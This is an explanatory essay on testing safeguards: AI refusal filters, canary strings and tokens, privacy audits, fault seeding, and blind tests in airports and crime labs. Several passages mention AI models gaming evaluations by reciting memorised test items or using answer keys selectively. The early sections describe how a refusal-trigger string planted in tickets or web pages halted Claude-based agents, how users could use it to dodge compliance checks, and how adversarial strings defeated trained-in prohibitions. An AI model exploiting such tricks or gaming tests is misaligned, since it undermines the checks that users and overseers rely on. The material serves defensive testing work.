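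The string also had more harmful uses. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that an attacker could put it in a support ticket, a log file or a shared chat. Many programs resend the whole conversation at every turn, so a single copy could block all later replies until somebody deleted it. Users could also put the string in their own messages to stop a Claude-based program from checking whether they followed the rules. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, says an automated audit could end before checking anything and still appear to have finished normally, and advises recording such an audit as incomplete.

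In March 2026, Wikipedia editors used the string against TomWikiAssist, an AI agent built on Claude that had been writing articles in breach of the site's rules. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the string stopped the agent once but failed on a second attempt, apparently because the operator had changed the code by then. Gizmodo reported only that it hadn't worked, but the agent's own blog supports the account of two attempts. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) describes scheduled sessions that stopped without an error message whenever they fetched the agent's Wikipedia talk page. Finding the cause took twelve hours, and the operator fixed the problem by replacing the string before Claude could read it.

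The string no longer works. It was missing from Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* by 13 May 2026, and Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by that month. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* still offered no replacement. Most real refusals now come with a policy area, such as biology or cyberattacks, so developers learn more from them. But anyone who wants to trigger one has to send a request that a classifier is likely to block. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company charges for some blocked requests, including biology ones, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, so honest testers may have to pay too.

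Attackers can still stop AI tools without a special string. The security company ESET found that hackers had put a request for help with a nuclear weapon in a comment in a malicious script, hoping an AI scanner would refuse to read further.

### What a successful test proves

A test string shows, at most, that the safeguard is switched on and connected along the path the test took. A test typed into a phone app gives no evidence about whether the safeguard works on uploaded files or in other companies' products that use the same model.

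If the match is hard-coded, a refusal may not even show that the filter is running. Suppose the engineers of a chat app add code that runs before the filter and refuses any message containing the test string. The filter then crashes, and the app passes messages to the model unchecked so that users don't lose service. The test string still gets a refusal, because the added code doesn't depend on the filter. Such a test is worse than none, since it falsely reassures everyone who runs it.

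Old test strings are useful for checking whether a conventional scanner reads an AI model's output. The testing tool garak tries to get a model to output the EICAR and GTUBE strings, which a virus scanner or spam filter behind the model should catch. There is no reason to expect a filter trained to recognise bomb recipes to react to either string.

### A made-up forbidden topic

A better test would have to go through the AI filter itself. The following design is a proposal, not an existing product.

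Suppose the company behind the chat app invents a crystal called velmorite and publishes a few facts about it, such as that people make it by soaking copper leaves in moon vinegar for three nights. The company trains its filter to block requests for velmorite recipes, alongside real requests about explosives. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) learn from artificial examples based on written lists of harmful and harmless topics, so a company with such a filter could add velmorite recipes to the harmful list and retrain the filter. It would put innocent questions, such as what colour velmorite is, on the harmless list. Including a harmless list made the filters in the paper over 40 percent more robust.

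The company would not train the model behind the filter to refuse velmorite questions. If the filter fails, the user gets a silly recipe and knows the filter isn't working. With a real request about explosives, the model would probably refuse by itself, so the user couldn't tell that the filter had failed.

If the app blocked every velmorite recipe, though, people would soon paste them into web pages to stop the model from reading, as they did with Claude's string. The app should therefore block velmorite only during a test:

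1. The user presses a button in the settings and receives a random code that works only on that account and expires after ten minutes.
2. The user asks for a velmorite recipe in their own words and adds the code.
3. The app removes the code, and the filter scores the rest of the message as it would any other.
4. If the filter flags the message and the code is valid, the app blocks the message and shows a notice that it has recognised a test, with the time and the name of the filter.
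5. If the filter doesn't flag the message, the model answers it and the test has failed.

The test input sets off the safeguard only if it combines a velmorite recipe with a valid code. Strangers can't put a working code on a web page, because they don't know the user's code. Since codes expire, one left in a stored conversation can't block replies for long. The notice tells users why the app stopped, which would have saved TomWikiAssist's operator twelve hours. Willison reported that after the outcry over Fable 5's hidden restrictions, Anthropic promised users a visible sign whenever the restrictions applied.

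The app would also ignore codes inside documents. A commenter in *blocking claude*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, suggested a similar fix for Claude's string, in which Claude would react to it in a user's prompt but not in text fetched by a tool. This works only if the app keeps the prompt and the fetched text separate, and many programs paste them together. Those programs would have to rely on the codes being secret and short-lived to prevent abuse.

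A test that ignores documents can't show whether the filter reads uploaded files, where somebody might hide a dangerous request. The company could offer a separate code for a single upload, much as EICAR offers zipped copies of its file. If the company had separate filters for different dangers, it would also need more than one imaginary topic. For example, a filter for biological weapons could have an imaginary germ, because a test with velmorite would not show whether that filter was on.

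| Fault | Would a hard-coded string reveal it? | Would a velmorite request reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The app sends messages around all safety checks | Yes | Yes |
| The filter has crashed and lets everything through | No | Yes |
| Somebody has set the blocking threshold far too high | No | Probably |
| The filter no longer recognises requests about explosives | No | Perhaps not |
| The filter misses requests in an unusual disguise | No | Only if testers try that disguise |

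Users choose their own wording, so they could also measure how well the filter recognises velmorite. By the rule of three, 300 varied requests without a miss would suggest a miss rate below 1 percent. That figure would apply only to velmorite, because real requests about explosives vary far more and the people who write them have no published fact sheet to work from.

### The purple experiment

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested AI safeguards in the laboratory with a stand-in rule that counted an output as unsafe if it contained the word "purple". Nobody can dispute whether an output breaks this rule, so any failure must come from how the safeguard enforces the rule, not from a vague definition of harm.

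Researchers used ChatGPT to produce 3,552 questions that might bring up the word "purple", and trained three small open models to avoid it. Before training, one of the models, Vicuna, avoided the word in only 10.9 percent of its answers. With the better of two training methods, all three models avoided it every time on ordinary questions. The researchers then used a program to search for strings of text that would bring the word back when added to a question. With these strings, the models avoided "purple" at most 3.5 percent of the time. Further training protected the models against strings of this kind until the researchers searched for new ones. A simple filter that checked the output for the word resisted the attacks.

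These models are weak by today's standards, and the attackers had full access to them, so the percentages don't carry over to current products. The method is still useful because the worst possible result is the name of a colour, so researchers can publish every question, attack and answer. The experiment also shows why the harmless stand-in should be a topic rather than a word. When the researchers asked a trained model what red and blue make, it described a colour "intermediate between the two". That answer avoids the forbidden word but still gives the information away, which would be a serious failure if the question were about explosives.

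A public stand-in could also help attackers. Kim and colleagues note that attacks developed against one model often work on others. An attack that gets a request about velmorite past a filter may well get one about explosives past it too, and attackers could practise it without asking for anything that would get them banned. To slow them down, the company could limit each account to 20 codes a day, with one request per code. An honest tester would then need 15 days to send 300 requests, but 15 testers could do it together in one day. Attackers could open several accounts too, so the company should look for accounts that use their codes on strangely worded requests.

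A dishonest company could make its filter excellent at catching velmorite while neglecting explosives. Secret markers are harder to prepare for. Even then, the notice alone doesn't prove which filter produced it. A public test is much better at finding accidental failures, such as a crashed filter or an update that disconnected it.

Parents who use OpenAI's alerts about their teenagers could benefit from a similar test. A parent would get a code, type a made-up sign of distress into the teenager's account and wait for an alert marked as a test. If it arrived, the parent would know that the accounts were linked, the software was running and OpenAI had the right contact details. The parent still wouldn't know whether the software would recognise distress in the teenager's own words.

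## Planting marked records to check filters that act out of sight

A parent who tests an alert can watch it arrive, but some safeguards act entirely inside a company. An AI developer may filter test questions out of its training data, or use a training method meant to stop the model from memorising personal details. A software company may keep intruders out of its files.

A canary is a unique marked item that somebody plants behind such a safeguard, where it can reveal a failure. If the item turns up where it shouldn't, or somebody uses it, the safeguard has let something through. The name comes from the birds that coal miners used to detect poisonous gas. Unlike a public test input, a canary usually works best when few people know where it is.

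### Fake keys and files

The simplest canaries are fake credentials and documents, known as canary tokens. Krebs on Security (2023) describes a fake Amazon Web Services key that looks like the key to a company's cloud account but opens nothing, and its owner gets an alert when somebody tries it. Other tokens are Word or Excel files that send an alert when someone opens them. Thinkst Canary, which makes canary tokens, advises customers in *What are Canarytokens?* to give the file a tempting name, such as a list of administrator accounts, and to put it where an attacker would find it but employees wouldn't. Since nobody has an honest reason to touch the token, almost any use of it is suspicious.

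The software company Grafana Labs caught an intruder this way in April 2025. According to its *Canary tokens* (2025), the attacker exploited a faulty automated workflow on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and copied secret keys. The attacker then used a program called TruffleHog to test which keys worked. One was a fake AWS key, and testing it triggered an alert to the security team, which contained the intrusion within minutes. The company had planted a different fake key in each code repository, so the team could also tell from the alert where the attacker had got in.

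Some alarms come from people who mean no harm. Before Grafana Labs told its staff about the tokens, a few employees set them off while looking around. A writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center posted fake AWS keys publicly on GitHub, and somebody tried them within minutes, but almost all the attempts came from a single company. An owner can often resolve such cases by asking whoever used the key.

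The absence of an alert is harder to interpret. An intruder may have taken other files and never touched the token, or recognised it as a fake. *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* (Ayrey, 2024) explains that TruffleHog can identify the free AWS tokens from one popular website without trying them, because a key's identifier reveals which Amazon account it belongs to. Grafana Labs was using Thinkst's paid tokens, which are protected against this. Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* points out that AWS does not log every request, so some uses of a planted key go unrecorded. Tokens also cannot raise an alert if the owner's monitoring breaks down, which is why Grafana Labs advises setting a few off on purpose.

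A token going off can be much stronger evidence than a token staying silent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody broke into a company's files this year. An intruder would set off the company's token 40 percent of the time, and in a year without a break-in there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an employee sets it off by accident. If the token goes off, the probability of a break-in rises from 10 to about 98 percent. If it stays silent, the probability only falls to about 6 percent. Silence from more tokens is more convincing. If ten tokens worked independently, the chance that an intruder would set off none of them is only 0.6 percent. But free tokens don't work independently against a scanner that recognises them, because if it recognises one it will recognise all ten.

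Outsiders can also plant fake secrets if the safeguard is supposed to protect something they hand over. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the security firm Dragos sent AI providers about two million prompts, each containing its own fake secrets. Attackers used secrets from prompts sent to three of the providers. In some cases Dragos had set a "zero data retention" flag, which tells the provider not to store the prompt. McDaniel's *Dragos Canary Study* (2026) adds that somebody tested stolen AWS keys within hours. OpenRouter, which passes its customers' prompts on to many providers, has since removed three of those providers.

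Dragos needed no access to the providers' computers for this. But its canaries don't show how the thieves got the prompts. If the thieves read the prompts as they arrived, a provider could have kept its promise not to store anything and still have leaked the secrets. The other providers may also have leaked prompts without being detected, because a thief who only wanted to read them would have had no reason to try the keys.

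### The BIG-bench string

Publishers of test questions can plant canaries in their own data. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tasks for language models, has a canary, a long random string, in every task file. Its creators ask developers to drop every document that contains the string, because a model that has seen the tasks in training may score well from memory rather than ability. A model has practically no chance of guessing the string, so one that can recite it must have trained on at least one such document. Many later test sets include the BIG-bench string in their own canaries so that existing filters would remove those test sets too.

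Many models can recite the canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two models from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* found that Gemini 3 Pro reliably reproduced the string, and encouraged readers to test this themselves. Anyone who does has to make sure the chatbot isn't looking the string up on the web.

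A model could have learned the string without ever seeing a test question, because people also quote it on ordinary web pages, including blog posts about testing AI. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* makes this point about Google's model.

Google has never filtered by the canary string, so the string's appearance in Gemini's output does not reveal a broken filter. Dave Orr confirmed that the company uses other methods. A commenter who claimed direct knowledge of Gemini argued that these are stronger because they look for the test questions themselves, whether or not the string is present. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* disagrees, because Google can only look for tests it has thought of.

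Claude Opus 4.5 is a more puzzling case because Anthropic reports in the model's system card that it dropped documents containing the string. Some text with the string must have got past the filter, but nobody outside the company knows how. Anthropic acknowledges that unusual formatting can hide documents from its checks, and gives an example from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The question asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model calculated the fraction as 27903/32768, which would make the sum 60,671, but then gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic found that rephrased AIME questions and solutions had stayed in the training data despite its efforts, and it asked people who write tests to attach canaries.

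When a model writes out the test questions themselves, an innocent explanation is much less plausible. GPT-4's base version recalled large parts of the code for several BIG-bench tasks, according to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024). *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four public base models, which have not yet had the training that turns models into assistants. Researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to produce 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with the official solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9 percent. One of the problems ERNIE recited included the original's misspelling "examble", which worked as an accidental canary. Across 20 tests, ERNIE had the highest average of the four models, 85.2.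 When the researchers marked every recited question as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest.

Test authors can also plant a question whose official answer is deliberately wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes this kind of canary. A model that gives that wrong answer may have had access to the answer key, though coincidence or a bug in the scoring program could produce the same result. A model that uses the key selectively may avoid detection by not using it on questions that look strange.

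A model's failure to recite the string is poor evidence that its training data was clean. A developer could delete the string and train on the questions, and copies of the questions may circulate without it. Checking only for exact copies also misses much of what a model has memorised. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) detected significantly more memorised text once they counted near-exact copies.

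### Measuring what a model has memorised

A model can memorise something without reciting it when asked. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed a more sensitive measure of memorisation for companies that train on private text. They first added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on it. When they typed the sentence up to the first few digits of the number, the model completed the number.

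To measure memorisation, they planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers. After training, they calculated how likely the model considered each version of the sentence and ranked them all. The planted number came first, about 15 times as likely as the runner-up. They defined a canary's exposure as

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one).

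A canary that ranks first in a list of a billion has an exposure of about 30, the highest possible. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, the canary typically ranks halfway down the list, which gives an exposure of about 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker with access to the model would need.

Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, a Google feature, trained on millions of users' emails, that suggests how to finish a sentence. They planted phrases of random words, some once and others up to 10,000 times. The rarest phrases left no measurable trace. Even 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only 10, which puts the phrase in the top thousandth of the alternatives but far from first. A much smaller translation system memorised its planted phrase completely after four copies. The result therefore applies only to a model trained in the same way on a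 similar amount of data.

Measuring exposure requires adding text to the training data and reading the model's probabilities, so only the company or someone it gives access to can do it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure anyway, because it can reveal slight memorisation that doesn't show in the model's answers.

Outsiders who can only ask questions may miss a great deal. To measure how much, *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) planted 16-character secrets in models and trained them to refuse requests for the secrets. The researchers knew the secrets were there, so they could check what a limited number of questions failed to reveal.

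### Testing a mathematical privacy promise

Some training methods come with a mathematical promise called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. Take two sets of training data, x and x′, that differ by one person's record. A training method M keeps the promise if, for every set of outcomes S,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing your record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. If ε is 0, your record makes no difference beyond that allowance. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, and if it is 4, the factor is about 55.

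An auditor can test the promise with a canary. The auditor has the model trained many times, sometimes with a planted record and sometimes without it, and guesses from each finished model whether the record was there. Let S be the outcomes in which the auditor says yes. When the record was there, the probability of a yes is the true positive rate, TPR. When it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate, FPR. The promise then becomes

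TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Subtracting δ, dividing by FPR and taking logarithms gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose the auditor detects 30 percent of the planted records, with false alarms in 1 percent of the runs without one. If δ is negligible, ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. A developer who had promised an ε of 2 would be wrong, because at that level an auditor with 1 percent false alarms could detect at most 7.4 percent of the planted records. If the percentages come from 1,000 runs with the record and 1,000 without, allowing for chance means the auditor can be 95 percent sure only that ε is at least about 2.7, which is still above the promised 2.

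An audit that fails to detect a planted record proves very little, because a more skilful auditor might have succeeded. If the auditor says yes equally often with and without the record, the formula gives ε ≥ 0, which is true of every model. Only a mathematical proof can put an upper limit on ε, but an audit can expose mistakes that programmers make when they turn the proven method into code.

Training a model hundreds of times is far too expensive for most companies. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, get by with one. They prepare many canaries and flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, they guess which ones they included and skip those they are unsure about. Before anyone looks at the model, the odds that a given canary is in the data are even. Differential privacy, leaving δ aside, lets the model shift those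 odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so each guess is right with probability at most

e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

For an ε of 1, the expected share of correct guesses is at most 73 percent. Luck could push the score higher, but by a formula in the paper, 86 correct guesses out of 100 would rule out an ε of 1 with 95 percent confidence. In a test on an image classifier, Steinke and colleagues showed that ε was at least 1.8, while the proof guaranteed that it was at most 4. One person's data could therefore change the probability of some outcome by a factor of about 6, and perhaps by as much as 55. The test used access to the model's internals throughout training, which few outsiders will ever get.

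Later work found limits to the shortcut. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the bound can fall short of the true ε even when the auditor tunes everything carefully. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) addresses one cause, interference between canaries in the same model. Choosing canaries that interfere less improved the audits, but audits with many training runs still performed better.

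### Canaries that are too easy to spot

A canary is useful only if the safeguard treats it like the records it represents. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a filter that drops training examples with an unusually strong effect on the model. The filter reduced the audit's lower bound on ε from 2.45 to 0.65 because it removed the canaries before the model could memorise them. Some of this apparent protection may be real, since the filter should also remove people's records if they are equally unusual. But the audit now reveals very little about the remaining, ordinary records.

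Carlini and colleagues recommend odd canaries for estimating the worst case and ordinary-looking ones for the average case. *ContextLeak* (2025) used several designs, including 64 random digits and letters and the false sentence "The sun rises in the west." Nobody will produce the random characters by accident, so finding them is almost certain proof of a leak, but a simple program can remove such strings. The false sentence blends in better, but a model might have learned it elsewhere. To test whether a company keeps customer records out of its training data, an auditor could combine both advantages by inventing a customer with a plausible name, an ordinary street address and an order number that exists nowhere else. Grafana Labs similarly recommends calling a fake key AWS_API_CREDS rather than CANARY_TOKEN_AWS.

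Removing canaries that resemble useful information also hurts an agent's performance. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) planted identifying codes in web pages and server responses so that investigators could trace an AI agent to its owner. Agents that read everything solved 46 percent of a set of hacking challenges. They solved 27 percent when a filter removed anything that looked like a tracking code, and 9 percent when the filter searched specifically for the planted markers.

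*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a way for an outsider to test whether an AI company trains on its customers' private documents. An auditor opens ordinary accounts, uploads realistic documents that each contain a hidden trigger, asks questions about them, and consistently rewards answers with a particular bias. If a later model shows that bias whenever the trigger appears, the company has probably trained on data from those accounts. Both the accounts and the documents have to pass as a real customer's, because a company that identifies the auditor's accounts can leave them out and still train on other customers' documents.

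## Mixing known test cases into real traffic to estimate what is missed

A canary that turns up in the wrong place shows that a safeguard failed, but not how many other failures there were. To estimate that number, a tester can seed real work with test cases that look like all the others but whose right answers the tester knows. If a safeguard catches 80 percent of the seeded cases, it has probably caught about 80 percent of the real ones, as long as both are equally easy to catch.

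### Planting faults in software

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and counting how many tagged animals turn up in a second catch. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with the idea of estimating the number of software faults similarly, by adding marked ones. Suppose a manager plants 100 faults in a program, and a tester who doesn't know which they are finds 80 of them, along with 40 real faults. Those 40 are probably about 80 percent of the real faults, so the program had about 50 and about 10 remain.

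In general, if the manager plants S faults and the tester finds s of them along with r real ones, then

real faults ≈ r × S/s, and real faults still hidden ≈ r × (S − s)/s.

The estimate is unreliable when s is small. In an example from the 1977 report, a program has 80 real faults and 20 planted ones, and the tester finds 25 faults in all. If five of them are planted, the formula gives the correct number of real faults, 80. If six are planted, it gives 63, and if four are, it gives 105. If the tester finds no planted faults, the formula divides by zero. The report therefore also gives a version that adds one to each count. If f is the number of faults found, both planted and real, this version estimates the total number of faults, including planted ones, as (f + 1)(S + 1)/(s + 1) − 1.

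The estimate assumes that planted and real faults are equally easy to find, and planting more faults doesn't make that true. A manager in a hurry may plant obvious mistakes, such as a misspelt name, while several people have already overlooked the remaining real faults. The tester then finds nearly all the planted faults, and the formula gives a falsely low estimate of how many real ones remain.

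Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested the assumption that planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. According to a later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, they took 17 independently written Pascal programs that did the same job and made 408 versions, each with one planted fault. They measured how long each version ran, on average, before it failed. Some planted faults and some real ones were very hard to find, which supports the idea that the two can be about equally difficult. But faults of the same type varied widely in difficulty, and occasionally a planted fault corrected a real one.

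Programmers now mostly plant faults to find gaps in their tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and checks whether the existing tests fail. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives the example of a program that divides x by y by counting how many times y can be subtracted from x. One altered copy, or mutant, starts counting at 1 instead of 0. Another subtracts from y instead of x, so it always divides y by itself. Testing only 2 ÷ 2 would catch the first mutant, which answers 2, but not the second, which correctly answers 1. Adding 7 ÷ 2 would expose both.

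Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers make small mistakes, and that tests which catch small mistakes also catch most complicated ones. In 2014, René Just and colleagues checked this against 357 real faults from five open-source programs. For 73 percent of the faults, the tests that exposed them also caught mutants that other tests had missed. This is good support for mutation testing, but more than a quarter of the real faults had no such counterpart among the usual mutants. In 2021, Goran Petrović and colleagues reported on almost 15 million mutants at Google, where programmers who saw mutants wrote more tests. They also examined serious faults that Google had already fixed, and found that mutants would often have revealed the missing test.

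### False weapons on X-ray screens

Airport security officers look at thousands of X-ray images of bags and almost never see a bomb, so many airports test them with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-rays of some passengers' bags. Officers who report the weapon learn at once that it was a test. An officer's hit rate is the share of these false weapons they catch. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), officers at many airports under European Union rules who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again. The average hit rate at the airport in the study was 88 percent.

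The system can't estimate how many real bombs get through, because there are almost none to count. It also tests only the officer, since the software adds the weapon after the machine has scanned the bag. To check the machine and the bag search as well, a covert tester has to bring a dummy weapon through.

False weapons also keep officers alert, because people miss more of what they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game about searching for illegal items spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those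 that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets and how to prevent it. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and working in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also caused more false alarms.

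Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets through the work, as airports do. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only one screen in ten had a T. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary screens helped the students find more of the real ones, with hardly any false alarms. When students had to look for both T and O, the planted letters mainly helped them find whichever of the two was planted more often. Eye tracking showed that the students looked more readily at letters resembling the planted target, but didn't examine more letters on each screen. If this applies to airports, planting fake guns will do little to help officers find bombs.

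The planted images must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of them, and 34 percent looked wrong in some way. Some weapons seemed to pass through a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them. The problem affected 65 percent of the images with loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those with a bag. An officer who learns to spot such flaws could detect most of the planted weapons and still miss real ones.

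### Made-up cases in a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories routinely give their analysts proficiency tests, but the analysts usually know they are being tested. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) note that American laboratories in a 1977 national study made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones. They describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began mixing made-up cases into its ordinary work in 2015.

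A separate quality division invents a suspect, an address and an offence, and prepares the evidence, such as a tube of blood with a known amount of alcohol or a crowbar with a colleague's fingerprints. The staff deliver the evidence to the police property room with a request for analysis in a real officer's name. They warn the officer, who might otherwise reveal the test if an analyst calls with a question. By 2018 the centre aimed for made-up cases equal to 5 percent of each section's monthly work.

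Analysts completed 901 made-up cases by the end of 2018. In 40 of them, firearms examiners knew they were being tested. Analysts spotted 51 of the other 861, or about 6 percent. They recognized some blood samples because the handwriting on the form was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. One examiner correctly identified a test after saying the gun "smelled familiar", though she had never handled it. The centre gives a Starbucks gift card to anyone who identifies a made-up case and explains how, and charges $1 for a wrong guess. It uses the explanations to make future cases more realistic.

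The centre judged the results of all 901 cases satisfactory, but this is much stronger evidence for some kinds of work than for others. By the rule of three, 381 blood-alcohol cases without an error put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.8 percent. There were only 16 DNA cases, so the true error rate there could have been as high as 17 percent.

"Satisfactory" also included some answers that were merely not wrong. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 made-up cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. No examiner declared a false match or ruled out a true one, but they called 31 percent of the true matches and 74 percent of the true non-matches inconclusive. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so "inconclusive" was often a reasonable answer. Still, an inconclusive result does little to help a defendant whose gun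 did not fire the bullet.

The made-up cases also revealed faults in procedures. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work, so the centre added a third check. Samples without alcohol were used to measure false alarms, and *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that all 89 tested negative.

By September 2025 the Houston Forensic Science Center had submitted 4,078 made-up cases and spent about 5,000 hours making the evidence, according to its *Board of Directors Public Meeting Minutes* (2025). That is a little over an hour per case. The center's *Board Packet 05.08.26* (2026) shows that the programme was still running in spring 2026. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that such programmes can give courts the error rates they need to judge forensic evidence.

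### Estimating what an AI filter misses

An AI company could combine these methods. Suppose the invented company with the chat app sends every message its filter flags to human reviewers, who confirm or dismiss each flag. Over a month, a tester uses ordinary accounts to send 200 requests for instructions for making explosives. The filter flags 190 of them, and the reviewers, who can't tell them from the other flagged messages, confirm all 190. The reviewers also confirm 570 real requests of the same kind that month.

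The filter and reviewers together caught 190 of the 200 planted requests, or 95 percent. If they also caught 95 percent of the real ones, the 570 they caught came from a total of about 600 (570/0.95), and about 30 got past. The company can now estimate how common such requests are, which it could not do by counting blocks alone. It would also notice a broken filter, because the number of planted requests caught would fall towards zero.

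The figure of 30 is uncertain because it depends on only ten planted misses. With 190 catches in 200 tries, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 91.0 to 97.6 percent. Applying the same formula to each end gives

570 × 0.024/0.976 ≈ 14 and 570 × 0.090/0.910 ≈ 56.

Luck also affects how many of the real requests get through, which widens the range, so an honest summary would be "about 30 missed, with a likely range of roughly 12 to 60". With 2,000 planted requests and 1,900 caught, the range from the catch rate alone would narrow to between 24 and 37, but luck would still affect how many real requests get through.

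The company has to count planted and real requests in the same way. Suppose the filter flags 190 of the 200 planted requests, but the reviewers wrongly dismiss 10 of those. If the company counts flags for the planted requests and confirmations for the real ones, it will still report 30 misses. But the filter and reviewers together caught only 180 of the planted requests, or 90 percent, so there were probably about 633 real requests, of which 63 got past.

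Reviewers can also confirm harmless messages by mistake, which inflates the 570. The tester should therefore also plant some innocent chemistry questions, as Houston does with clean blood. The report should include the outcome of every planted case, including those that reviewers marked "unsure".

Where the tester plants a request determines what it tests. A request added directly to the review queue, like a fake gun image on an X-ray screen, tests only the reviewers. A request typed into the app goes through the filter first, so it tests both. If a planted request is missed, the company can find out which part failed by checking whether the filter flagged it.

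### When real requests are harder to catch

People who really want to make explosives may disguise their requests as fiction or spread them over several messages. If the tester plants only plain requests, the company will underestimate its misses without any warning in the numbers. The 1977 report on software faults deals with this by sorting faults into categories of difficulty and making a separate estimate for each. A company could do the same:

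| Kind of request | Planted | Planted and caught | Real and caught | Real and missed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 160 | 152 | 540 | 28 |
| Disguised | 40 | 10 | 30 | 90 |

The reviewers have still confirmed 570 real requests, but the estimated number of misses is now 118, almost four times the earlier estimate. Most of the misses are disguised requests, which make up only about 5 percent of the confirmed ones. The new estimate is also very uncertain, because the safeguard caught only 10 of the 40 planted disguised requests. The number of real disguised requests it missed could be from about 40 to 200, so the tester should plant more of them next time.

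Sorting doesn't help with disguises that neither the company nor the tester has thought of, and attackers look for these. If the filter never catches requests in some obscure code, the company will have no confirmed examples, and a tester who doesn't know the code can't plant any. The estimate for that category would be zero however many people used the code.

The company can look for unknown gaps by using a second method of detection instead of planted requests, as in a tagging survey. The 1977 report credits M. Hyman with this version, in which two people look for faults separately and then compare their lists. Suppose people read a random sample of the month's messages, without knowing which ones the filter flagged, and find 100 dangerous requests. If the filter and reviewers had caught 95 of those, the estimated catch rate is again 95 percent, and nobody had to guess how attackers write.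 But if only 600 of a million messages were dangerous, people would have to read well over 160,000 to find 100.

A second AI filter could read them all, but the two filters may miss the same requests. Those requests appear on neither list, so the overlap looks larger than it should and the estimate of misses is too low. If each filter instead specialises in a different kind of request, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

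### Who holds the list

An outsider has no reason to trust these figures if the company writes the planted requests, knows which they are and counts the results. A careless company might choose easy requests, and a dishonest one could tell its reviewers what to look for. An independent tester should therefore write the planted requests and keep the list of them. The company needs to commit to its results before it sees that list.

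It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and there is no practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A company that publishes the hash of its log can keep the log private and still be unable to alter it later without anyone noticing. The procedure could work like this:

1. The tester writes 200 requests and publishes a hash of the list, including the correct answer for each one, so the tester can't change the list later either.
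2. The tester sends the requests over a month, from ordinary accounts and at irregular times.
3. The company records what its filter and reviewers decided about each message, and publishes a hash of the log every day.
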